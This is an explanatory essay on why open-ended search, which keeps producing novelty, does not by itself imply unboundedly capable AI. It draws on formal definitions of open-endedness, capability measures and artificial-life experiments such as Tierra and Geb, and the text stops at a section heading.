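# Why unbounded novelty does not imply unbounded capability

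## The argument from endless search to ever more capable AI

Open-ended search is a computational process designed to keep producing new artifacts (behaviours, programs, environments, problems) without converging on a final answer. It is modelled on biological evolution, which has kept producing new kinds of organism for several billion years. Evolution also produced human intelligence, so some AI researchers hope that a program as inventive as evolution would eventually produce very capable AI, and then even more capable AI.

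The hope that endless search will produce ever more capable AI joins a claim about novelty to a claim about capability. Novelty is difference from what a system has produced before, and capability is how well the system performs on tasks fixed independently of its output. The connection between the two matters in a dispute over self-improving AI, in which one side holds that nobody can build a greater intelligence without first understanding how intelligence works.

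### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that side of the case in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an essay published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. The essay disputed a prediction associated with the writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil that ever smarter machines will soon surpass all human capabilities. Vinge and Kurzweil call this tipping point the singularity, and Kurzweil expected it by 2045. Allen and Greaves allowed that something like it might happen one day, but thought it would take a very long time.

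*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Faster hardware alone will not produce human-level AI, they argued, because the hardware needs software. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves doubted all three routes. Brain science would have to speed up enormously, and they saw no sign of that. Duplicating a brain would require knowing how the scanned parts behave, which also depends on brain science. They thought AI research was neither close to human-level AI nor improving exponentially.

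They called the common obstacle the complexity brake. *The Complexity Brake*, a later blog post, reprints the paragraph in which they observe that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Their main example is the brain. A computer chip holds billions of identical transistors, so an engineer who understands one understands a great many. But evolution shaped each neural circuit separately, and scientists find more variation the more closely they look, so the subject gets harder as they learn more about it. One reader of the blog post objected that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there.

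Allen and Greaves gave no rate for any of this. AI Impacts fairly objects that slow progress and a long way to go do not settle whether research will reach its goal by a particular date, and that the article offers only qualitative evidence for either claim.

The brake first limits understanding. It limits machines only given a second premise, that people cannot write the software that would set off a singularity without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". The extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, a web page that maps the argument, include this premise. Applied to AI research itself, the brake becomes the broader claim that intelligent systems get harder to improve as they become more complex. Someone could reject the premise about understanding and still accept the broader claim, since a system might be hard to improve by any method.

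### The reply from evolution

Cannon (2011) replied to the premise about understanding almost at once. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, dated 13 October 2011, he argued that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. He wrote that the resolution of brain scans was rising exponentially, and that a detailed enough model of a brain would think whether or not anyone could explain how. He agreed with Allen that a scan must capture the brain's activity over time as well as its structure, but saw no reason why the technology should improve only in spatial detail. A copied brain would be about as able as the original, however, so his argument accounts for machines that match people but explains much less about how they would go on improving.

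Evolution offers a broader reply. It produced eyes, wings and brains although nobody understood or planned any of them. Offspring varied, some variants left more descendants than others, and the process repeated from the survivors. In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, summed up the theory as the doctrine that to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie meant this as a criticism, but in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, the philosopher Dennett (2009) accepts it as a correct statement of what Darwin discovered and finds a similar inversion in Alan Turing's work on computing machines.

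The argument extends from organisms to software through Dennett's view that natural selection is a general algorithm. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* explains that he considers this algorithm "substrate neutral", meaning that it applies to any entity that copies itself and fits the logic of selection, whatever the material. DNA is the standard example, but the logic doesn't require it. If Dennett is right, a computer that copies programs with small changes and builds on some of the copies could repeat what happened in nature. The complexity brake would not stop it, because no one would need to know how the programs work at any stage.

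In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined, premise by premise, the reasoning that the evolution of human intelligence shows AI to be achievable. They found versions of it in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, and separated two arguments that are easily confused. The "argument from problem difficulty" is that if blind evolution produced intelligence, the problem cannot be very hard, and human engineers will probably solve it by some method. The "argument from evolutionary algorithms", which concerns blind search, is that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes. Computers will soon be fast enough to apply as much selection as nature did, so on this argument evolutionary programs will produce comparable results, including human-level intelligence.

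The second premise is the most problematic of the three, although it looks safe. Whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone able to consider the question will find that evolution produced their ancestors. We therefore cannot tell which case is true just from the fact that humans evolved. Philosophers call this effect observation selection. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this problem, such as the timing of major steps in evolution and traits that evolved more than once. They concluded that this evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, and that it should raise confidence in human-level AI. How much it should raise confidence depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason from their own existence.

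The premise about computing power has a problem of scale. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year of computing would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second, depending on how detailed each model neuron is. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶, and they judged that even a century of progress at the historical rate would not close the gap.

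A human engineer could avoid much of the waste in natural evolution. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that reliably kill kept arising. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. One of their suggestions is to build an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning directly. This would make the search much less blind, because the environment's builder would have to decide what counts as good reasoning.

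Their argument also extends only to results "comparable to some of the results that evolution produced", meaning human-level intelligence. Concluding that AI will keep improving requires a search that continues past that level.

### How an open-ended search works

Most evolutionary algorithms stop. A programmer states an objective, the program breeds from the candidates that score best on it, and after a few days the run either converges on a solution or gets stuck. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) contrast this with life on Earth, which they describe as one run of one algorithm that has never finished. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman had already devised novelty search, a simple method with some of this open-endedness, which selects candidates only for being different.

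Suppose the task involves a simulated robot with two legs, and the artifact is its controller, a list of numbers that sets how the joints move. After each trial the program records how far the robot travelled and the average height of its body, both in metres. These two features make up the behaviour space, the set of features by which the search tells one behaviour from another. An archive stores the results of past controllers. The search then repeats four steps:

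1. Mutate: copy a stored controller and change a few of its numbers at random.
2. Compare: run the copy, and measure how far its result lies from the nearest result in the archive.
3. Keep: if that distance exceeds a set threshold, add the copy to the archive, where it can become a parent.
4. Repeat from the first step.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the archive holds two gaits, one that covered 0.2 metres at a height of 0.8 and one that covered 1.0 metre at a height of 0.9. A mutant topples over and drags itself 0.6 metres at a height of 0.3. Its distance from the nearest stored gait is about 0.64, so the search keeps it. A second mutant walks 1.1 metres at a height of 0.9, farther than any earlier robot, but its result is only 0.1 from a stored gait, so the search discards it.

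A search with the fixed objective "travel as far as possible" would make the opposite choices. It would keep the walker, which is an improvement, and drop the crawler, which is worse than a gait it has already found. The case for novelty search is that the crawler might matter later. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a precursor to wings. It does not yet help with the objective, so a conventional algorithm discards it, along with everything that could have developed from it. An artifact that is useful mainly because something better can be built from it is called a stepping stone.

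Novelty search also differs from random search, which keeps no record of past behaviour and can produce the same fall a thousand times. Novelty search compares new behaviour with the archive, which steers it away from what it has already produced.

A robot on a flat floor has only so many interesting ways to move, and a maze has only so many places to go. Stanley and colleagues therefore regard novelty search as only partly open-ended, and think full open-endedness requires a process that produces new problems along with new solutions. For example, trees were once a new solution to the problem of survival, and they created an opportunity for the giraffe, which feeds high above the ground. Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) applies the idea to AI, with algorithms that endlessly generate challenging environments and solutions to them. Clune expects general AI to eventually turn up among the solutions.

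### The inference in steps

In these examples the search produces robots, mazes or imaginary animals, but the program that runs the search does not change. Recent systems have begun to search over versions of that program too. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, was to rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would increase its expected utility. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes AI agents that modify their own code and keep an archive of earlier versions to build on. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the 2025 system replaced the proof with a test of whether the change works in practice. This applies the reply from evolution to the AI's own code, because a test, unlike a proof, does not require anything to understand the change.

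With self-modifying agents in the picture, people can push the argument past human-level intelligence and remove the ceiling altogether. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, for instance, link open-endedness with "ever self-improving AI". In full, the inference runs:

1. The search never runs out of new designs.
2. Some of the new designs are better than the old ones.
3. The better designs accumulate.
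4. The better designs also improve the search.
5. So capability grows without limit.

Step 1 is a claim only about novelty. To support it, someone has to show that the supply of different artifacts does not run out. Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed two relevant conditions in 2014. The size and complexity of individuals should have no upper bound in principle, and each new individual should create new opportunities for others. A system could meet both conditions even if its products were not good at anything in particular.

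Steps 2, 3 and 4 are separate claims, and each needs its own support. Step 2 requires that the new designs keep including some that do better on tasks fixed in advance. Step 3 requires the search to recognise those designs, keep them and build on them. The robot that walked 1.1 metres shows that a search can find an improvement and fail to keep it. Step 4 concerns the searching program itself, whose own ability could stay the same while its designs improved.

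Three mechanisms might supply what the later steps of the argument need. Selection is any rule that determines which artifacts the search keeps and builds on. Transfer is improvement on one set of tasks that comes from what a system learned or found on another. For example, a system might get better at real problems by working on problems the search generated. Feedback is the effect of a system's gains on the speed or quality of its further search.

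Feedback is the easiest of these to take for granted, because many self-modifying agents work on programming. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that self-modification is also coding, so an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at modifying itself. If the task were poetry, the agent could get much better at writing poems without getting any better at rewriting its own code.

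## What novelty and capability mean, and why one does not entail the other

A small formal literature addresses the first step of that inference, an endless supply of new designs. For decades researchers called environments, learning agents and evolution "open-ended" without agreeing on what the term meant. Two recent definitions use an observer who judges whether what a system produces is new. Neither requires the products to be good at anything, and a system with no abilities can satisfy both.

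### Two definitions of open-endedness

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) sought to define open-endedness by a single elementary property, complaining that earlier authors had tied the term to a bundle of properties such as autonomy and the ability to form abstractions. They describe a process that generates tokens, which can be anything from goals to whole environments. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time $t$, it generates a token that is new to that observer at some later time $t'$. New tokens may be rare, as long as they never stop. The number of distinct tokens therefore has no limit, because each new application of the rule adds at least one more.

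A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on passes this test. Sigaud and colleagues give almost the same example, an agent whose goals are to count to larger and larger numbers, and call it simplistic. They suggest that a more demanding observer could require "substantially new" tokens, or that the process could be required to invent new kinds of goal as well as new goals, though they admit that the new kinds might be trivial too. The main limitation they name is that their definition does not imply progress in the agent's performance.

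Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, the position paper quoted earlier on "ever self-improving AI", gave a stricter definition. Their observer makes predictions. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later one, artifact number $T$. The loss, $\ell(t,T)$, measures how bad the prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over whatever is random in the artifacts. A system is novel to this observer if

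$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is". If the observer stops learning at time $t$, then for every future artifact $T$ there must be a later one, $T'$, that the observer would predict worse than $T$.

A system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

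For learnability, the target $T$ stays the same and the observer's experience varies. An observer who has seen $t'$ artifacts must predict the target better than one who has seen only $t$. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for a given observer if and only if it is novel and learnable. The counting program is not open-ended, because an observer who has worked out the rule predicts every later number perfectly.

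Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random static. The observer gradually learns the distribution of the static. After that, no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the television is no longer novel. In a second case, someone keeps switching the television to a new, randomly chosen kind of noise. Every switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the system is not learnable. Hughes and colleagues count this as an advantage over the definition by Sigaud and colleagues, which is less specific about what makes a token new. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) adopts both conditions and also gives television noise as an example of what the definition excludes.

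### Capability needs an outside test

Suppose a tester picks $n$ tasks in advance and gives each one a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The capability of an agent $a$ is then

$$C(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,s_i(a),$$

where $s_i(a)$ is the agent's score on task $i$. People can argue about the weights, and different weights will rank agents differently. But once the tester has chosen them, the search cannot raise its score by inventing problems that it happens to be able to solve.

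Cartoni and Baldassarre proposed a test of this sort in 2018. An agent first explores an environment for a long time with no goals or rewards from outside. Testers then give it tasks drawn at random from the same environment. Sigaud and colleagues think this test is practical, but say that it does not truly evaluate open-endedness. To do that, they would count the new goals an agent discovers over its life and extrapolate the curve. They would consider the agent open-ended if the count keeps climbing, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off. An agent could do well on either test and badly on the other.

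The most ambitious choice of tasks is every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit in that program halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well in one environment and badly in almost all others. Legg and Hutter therefore rate it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

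These weights can also be disputed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. The score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

These scores also have a ceiling, which matters more for the question of unbounded capability. A percentage cannot exceed 100. In Legg and Hutter's measure, no environment gives a total reward above 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score. By definition, then, capability measured on either scale cannot grow without limit.

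Claiming that capability is unbounded requires a scale with no upper limit. One candidate is difficulty. Legg and Hutter mention that it is natural to consider a problem hard if its simplest good solution is complex, and there is no limit to how complex a solution can be. Another candidate is task length, which is the time a skilled person needs for the longest job that an agent finishes half the time.

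*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) shows how to measure an ability on such a scale. The method plots a language model's success rate against the level of some cognitive demand and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. In one example, the levels run from 0 to 5 and the model's ability is 4.3. Because the levels are absolute, this score does not depend on which other systems took the test. The same method would work on a scale that extended to higher levels.

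### A random string that meets the stricter definition

The definition by Hughes and colleagues is much harder to satisfy than the one by Sigaud and colleagues, but a useless system can still satisfy it. The counterexample here is original to this report.

Toss a fair coin for ever and write down the results as one string of zeros and ones. Artifact $T$ is the first $T$ bits of that string, so artifact 3 might be 101 and artifact 4 might be 1011. The observer's loss is the number of bits guessed wrongly. An observer who has seen $t$ artifacts knows the first $t$ bits and has to guess the other $T-t$, each with a 50% chance of error. The expected loss is therefore

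$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]=\frac{T-t}{2}.$$

After ten artifacts, the observer expects 5 errors on artifact 20 and 10 errors on artifact 30. There is always a later artifact that is harder to predict, so the system is novel. After fifteen artifacts, the expected number of errors on artifact 20 falls to 2.5, so the system is also learnable. Both inequalities hold for every choice of times. But the system only tosses a coin and keeps the results. It can't walk, play a game or write a program, and its millionth artifact is no better at any of these than its first.

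A television that replays all its static from the beginning each time, with one new frame at the end, passes where the ordinary television fails. The replay makes past viewing useful for future predictions, and the extra frames make later artifacts harder to predict in full.

Hughes and colleagues require that the loss treat predictions and artifacts alike, and that the observer choose it without knowing anything about the system. Counting mismatched bits meets these requirements.

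Their appendices offer some variants of the definition. One replaces prediction with compression, so the observer measures how many bits it takes to store artifact $T$ given the artifacts already seen. This takes $T-t$ bits, which again rises with $T$ and falls with $t$. Another variant weakens learnability by requiring only that, as the observer sees more, the loss fails to fall with probability below some small number $\delta$. The string fails this version if it grows one bit at a time, because the observer would have guessed the new bit correctly half the time anyway. Letting it grow in blocks of 20 bits mostly fixes this. If the observer keeps the same guesses for the unseen bits, a new block then fails to lower the loss only if every guess in it was right, which has a probability of about one in a million.

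More trouble could come from Hughes and colleagues' remark that in practice it may help to subtract from the loss an estimate of the randomness that no amount of learning can remove. If that estimate included every coin toss the observer has not yet seen, it would equal $(T-t)/2$ and cancel the loss exactly. Whether the estimate should include those tosses is debatable, since an observer who waits will learn the result of every one. In any case, the subtraction is a proposal for building algorithms, not part of the definition.

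### What the observer's loss brings in

One possible reply is that the definition omits interestingness because the observer's loss determines it. The interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer decides are useful to learn about. Few people would choose to care about a million coin tosses, and the random string is not open-ended for an observer with a more sensible loss.

I think this reply is fair as far as it goes, but it concedes the point about capability.

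The two inequalities stay the same whatever the observer cares about, so they show something about skill only if the observer chose a loss that concerns skill.

Even when the loss measures only skill, novelty and learnability don't determine whether skill rises or falls. Suppose a search produces a series of chess programs, and an observer predicts each program's rating, with squared error as the loss. A coin toss decides whether each program is exactly as strong as the last or 2 points weaker, so ratings fall by an average of 1 point per program. An observer who knows this trend and has seen $t$ programs will predict the rating of program $T$ with an expected squared error of $T-t$. The series is novel because this error rises with $T$, and learnable because it falls with $t$, yet the programs keep getting worse.

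Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the same criticism in general terms. An agent that keeps generating novel and learnable policies, they write, does not necessarily acquire information that lets it perform better. Their own definition counts only useful information. It applies to bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and so learns about an unknown parameter $\theta$ that sets the payoffs. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$ as

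$$B_{\rho}=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_{\theta}(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A).$$

$B_\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that the choice of action $A$ must contain for the average reward $\bar r_\theta(A)$ to reach $\rho$. Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows at least in proportion to elapsed time.

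One of Zhu and Van Roy's examples resembles the random string. A slot machine has a limited number of levers, and each lever always pays the same amount, which was drawn at random between 0 and 1. That amount has infinitely many digits, so a single pull gives the agent an infinite amount of information. But the agent only needs to know which lever is best to play perfectly, and with eight levers that takes at most 3 bits. They therefore do not count the machine as open-ended.

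### Why capability still needs novelty

Endless growth in capability requires endless novelty, although the random string shows that novelty is not sufficient. Suppose a search never stops producing agents that beat the previous record on a fixed test. An agent that sets a new record cannot behave exactly as an earlier one did, because the same behaviour on the same test earns the same expected score. Each record therefore needs a new behaviour, and a search that runs out of new behaviours stops improving, however well it chooses among the old ones.

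This argument establishes novelty only in the plain sense used by Sigaud and colleagues, and only for an observer who can tell the behaviours apart. A system can also become more capable without becoming more surprising. If each generation of a robot walks exactly one metre farther than the last, an observer who predicts the distance will soon be right every time. The system would then not be open-ended for that observer under Hughes and colleagues' definition, even though the robot keeps improving.

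### Improvement without end, under a ceiling

A search could keep finding better designs forever and still never get past a certain level. If an agent's score after $t$ rounds is $1-1/t$, it scores 0.5 after two rounds, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. The score rises every round but never reaches 1. Sigaud and colleagues describe a physical case, in which an agent aims for higher and higher speeds that converge on its top speed. The agent always has a new target and always gets faster, but by less and less.

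Zhu and Van Roy's definition allows for this too. Their main example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches the agent turns on, plus some noise. Only about one switch in six has a positive value. An agent that knew the values of the first 100 switches could expect a reward of about 8, and one that knew the first 1,000 about 83, so the reward grows without limit as the agent learns. In a variant, the reward is either 1 or 0, and the same sum sets only the probability of getting 1. The average reward cannot exceed 1, but Zhu and Van Roy prove that this environment is also open-ended, because getting closer to 1 keeps requiring more information.

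The choice of scale can decide whether an improvement counts as bounded. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability $1-1/t$, and one mistake ruins the job. At 99% accuracy it has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps, and at 99.9%, one of 693 steps. As $t$ grows, accuracy approaches 100%, while the length of job the agent can manage grows roughly in proportion to $t$. But an agent with a top speed can never cover more ground in an hour than that speed allows, however much it refines its technique. Anyone who claims unbounded capability must therefore name the scale and give a reason why progress on it should continue. Existing systems may level off long before they reach a theoretical limit, as AdA, an agent that learns from a vast set of simulated tasks, began to do after about a month of training.

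### Go programs and language models

Hughes and colleagues give real examples in which open-endedness and general ability do not occur together. The first is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The artifacts they consider are the series of policies, or ways of playing, that AlphaGo went through in training. The later policies were novel to expert players because they included winning moves that professionals would rarely choose. They were also learnable, because people who studied AlphaGo's play improved their results against it. AlphaGo still went on to discover policies that beat people who had learned from the earlier ones.

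AlphaGo is therefore open-ended for a human observer, and it is also extremely capable at Go. That capability comes from the rules of the game, which people fixed long before AlphaGo existed and which determine who wins. AlphaGo cannot do anything other than play Go. On a test of 100 equally weighted tasks, one of which is Go, going from no skill to perfect play would add one percentage point to its score. Hughes and colleagues call this narrow superhuman intelligence, and say that this kind of self-play cannot by itself make discoveries that combine insights from distant fields.

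Even within Go, an open-ended search can leave large gaps. Other researchers searched for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues conclude that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a search has covered the whole problem.

In their account, whether AlphaZero is open-ended also depends on the observer, although its playing strength does not. An average player eventually stops learning from its games because its style becomes too strange to imitate, so for that player it is no longer open-ended. An oracle that already knew the best possible strategy, and judged each policy by how it fared against that strategy, would never have found AlphaZero novel.

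Foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, are the opposite case. They can do a wide range of tasks, but Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model the same data. Such an observer will eventually learn the whole distribution and then find nothing new in the model's output, just as with television static. No human could learn that much, so the models may look open-ended to people.

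Hughes and colleagues add two qualifications. The collection is not really fixed, because developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' interactions with people. A model could also, in principle, use the text it receives to keep recombining ideas without end, though they say it would need some external measure of whether the results are valid.

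## Artificial worlds and contests that keep changing without improving

The string of coin tosses and the weakening chess programs are hypothetical, but researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software and other man-made systems, have met the same problem in running programs. They build computer worlds in which simple agents copy themselves, mutate and compete. Many of these worlds keep changing for as long as they run, but it is much harder to show that the agents get better at anything.

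### Counting the adaptations that last

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a way to measure the change. Their idea is that a useful innovation tends to persist, so its age is evidence of its value. In the version that Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, applied to both software and fossils, every component of an evolving system has a counter. A component can be a gene, a whole genome or a family of species. Its counter goes up by 1 in each time step in which the component exists. The activity $a_i(t)$ of component $i$ is the total on its counter at time $t$, or 0 if the component has gone extinct. Three statistics summarise the system:

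$$D(t)=\#\{i: a_i(t)>0\},\qquad \bar A(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t),\qquad A_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\,a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1} a_i(t).$$

Diversity, $D$, is the number of components present. Mean activity, $\bar A$, is their average age. New activity, $A_{\text{new}}$, is the sum of the ages that fall between $a_0$ and $a_1$, divided by $D$. Components in this band are old enough that luck probably doesn't explain their survival, but young enough to count as new. If a world holds three genes aged 2, 50 and 400, and the band runs from 40 to 60, then diversity is 3, mean activity is about 151 and new activity is 50/3, or about 17.

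Bedau and colleagues place the band by running a control called a neutral shadow. Whenever an agent is born or dies in the real run, one is also born or dies in the shadow, but there the parent or the agent that dies is chosen at random, so usefulness has no effect on survival. Comparing the two runs gives the age beyond which survival is more likely to reflect an advantage than chance.

A system's class depends on the long-term trends in the three statistics. Bedau and colleagues defined classes 1, 2 and 3a. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon listed two more ways for a system to qualify for class 3 (unbounded evolution).

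| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2 | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3a | unbounded | positive | bounded |
| 3b | bounded | positive | unbounded |
| 3c | unbounded | positive | unbounded |

"Unbounded" here means that the highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time, as Maley explains in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*. A count that grows only logarithmically, which was enough for Sigaud and colleagues, would not qualify.

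The fossil record fell into class 3, but Echo, John Holland's model in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system belonged in class 3, and they made building a class 3 system a priority for the field.

All three statistics concern survival among whatever else is alive. None involves a task fixed in advance, so a system can pass while achieving very little. Suppose a world always holds 100 components: 50 rules that never die out and 50 strings of bits. Each string lasts 1,000 steps and is then replaced by a string one bit longer. Diversity stays at 100. New activity stays positive, provided that randomly chosen strings would die sooner. Mean activity rises without limit, by about 1 every two steps. This world belongs in class 3b, although the only things that have grown in it are the age of the rules and the length of the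 strings.

### Tierra, Geb and a test that proved too easy

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is the best-known early attempt at open-ended evolution in software. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves in a shared computer memory. Ray gave them no goal, and parasites soon evolved that used other programs' code to reproduce. But every run eventually stalled. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, describes the final state as one in which the only new variants are neutral, neither better nor worse at surviving than the old ones. The programs kept changing, so in the plainest sense Tierra never ran out of novelty.

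Maley suggests that this happened because most innovations in Tierra, apart from the first parasites, drove the previous type extinct instead of opening up unused resources. As a result, the number of niches hardly grew.

Alastair Channon's system, Geb, did not stall by these measures. It is a 20-by-20 grid that holds up to 400 agents. Each agent has a small neural network that grows according to rules in its genome and takes its inputs from the outputs of its neighbours' networks. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, mate with the agent in front of it or kill that agent. Geb has no scoring function, so whether a genome spreads depends only on which agents mate and which are killed.

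Every run began with agents whose genome was a single bit. For the first ten or twenty thousand steps, crude strategies such as "always go forward and kill" dominated. Then the same, more successful species took over in every run. Its members turned in tight circles while trying to fight and reproduce, and their signals kept one another spinning. An attacker had to time its approach exactly. Later, "rebels" appeared that picked up those signals, turned to face a spinning agent and held their direction. So far this looks like an arms race in which the agents become more skilful.

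Channon then applied the activity statistics to runs of six million time steps, in which agents reproduced more than 580 million times. He counted parts of the growth rules as components. Diversity could not grow for long, because a network can have only 20 nodes and the grid has room for few species. But mean activity kept rising, far faster than in the shadow run, and new activity stayed positive, which put Geb in class 3b. Seventeen of the twenty runs followed this pattern. Two of the others effectively ended in extinction, and in the last a freak mutation apparently left agents that never reproduced or moved forward.

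Nobody could say what the later agents had learned to do. Channon tried to understand the rebels' networks in detail but failed with many of them. He could report only that the species after the rebels shared characteristics with earlier ones but were different. According to Taylor and colleagues, Geb's behaviours become harder to observe the longer it evolves. They add that no artificial system had yet conclusively shown a long sequence of evolved behaviours. The later agents might still be better fighters than the early ones, but the statistics can't show whether they are, because they measure only how long each rule lasts.

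After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for faults in the test itself. He worried that the shadow population drifts away from the real one over time and so becomes a poor control. He revised the method to deal with this, and Geb passed again. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues argue in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (2016) that the few models that have passed fall so far short of nature's diversity and complexity that the result casts doubt on the test.

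In the toy model of Maley's that came closest to passing the test for open-ended evolution, parasites spread over a grid of hosts. Each host has a fixed pattern of 32 bits, each parasite has a genome of 32 bits, and a parasite's fitness is the number of bits that match. The first parasite matches none. Over 50 runs, diversity and mean activity grew without levelling off. New activity rose too, but it was still below that of the shadow model used for comparison when the runs stopped, so Maley had to extrapolate to claim a pass. Matching bits is the only skill parasites can improve, and a single lineage could reach the maximum in 32 favourable mutations, yet the statistics keep rising as parasites reach more hosts. Maley called the success "underwhelming" and concluded that there must be more to open-ended evolution than the test measures.

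### Long genomes and dull paths

Arend Hintze took the point further in 2019 with an even simpler model. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a path written in its genome as a sequence of the symbols right, left and forward. It earns points for every square it crosses, in inverse proportion to the number of other agents that crossed the same square. Agents with high scores have more offspring, so selection always favours paths that few others take, and a successful path loses its advantage once many agents follow it.

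Hintze measured complexity by compressing each genome with a standard file compressor and recording its compressed size. He measured diversity by taking one genome at random from each run and counting the single-symbol edits needed to turn one into another. Both measures rose exponentially over the generations, and he claimed that the model met every requirement for open-ended evolution proposed in several earlier publications. Yet the agents only wandered about, and Hintze himself found their behaviour underwhelming.

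His measure of complexity, compressed size, helps explain the mismatch. A compressor shortens a file by finding repetition. A thousand copies of "forward" shrink to almost nothing, whereas a thousand symbols picked at random need at least 198 bytes, because each carries about 1.58 bits of information. The random path scores far higher as a result. Compressed size also cannot keep growing exponentially unless the genomes get longer. Long, irregular paths succeed in this world and also score as complex, but they need not be useful elsewhere. Each path is fixed from birth, so even an agent with a million symbols could not respond to something it met on the way.

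Hintze concluded that researchers should work on better definitions of complexity and diversity and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. In his 2020 reply, *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor agreed about the definitions but rejected the second recommendation. He distinguishes novelty that explores an existing space of possibilities from novelty that opens up a larger one. Hintze's model has only the first kind. Each gene directly specifies a movement, and the world has no physics that could give a combination of genes any other effect. The scoring rule is also fixed. Only the population of other agents varies, and Taylor attributes the little open-endedness the model has to that population. He contrasts this with evolved creatures in simulated physical worlds, where genes describe structures and behaviour results from how those structures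 interact with the world.

Taylor also thinks Hintze conflated two goals, reaching a chosen level of complexity and sustaining innovation. Tierra produced complex and diverse programs early on but then stopped innovating, and that halt gave rise to open-endedness research. On this view, Hintze's dull agents don't discredit the field, because his model was never fully open-ended.

That is a good defence of the research topic, but Taylor doesn't claim that agents in a richer world would also be more capable.

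### Complexity by drift

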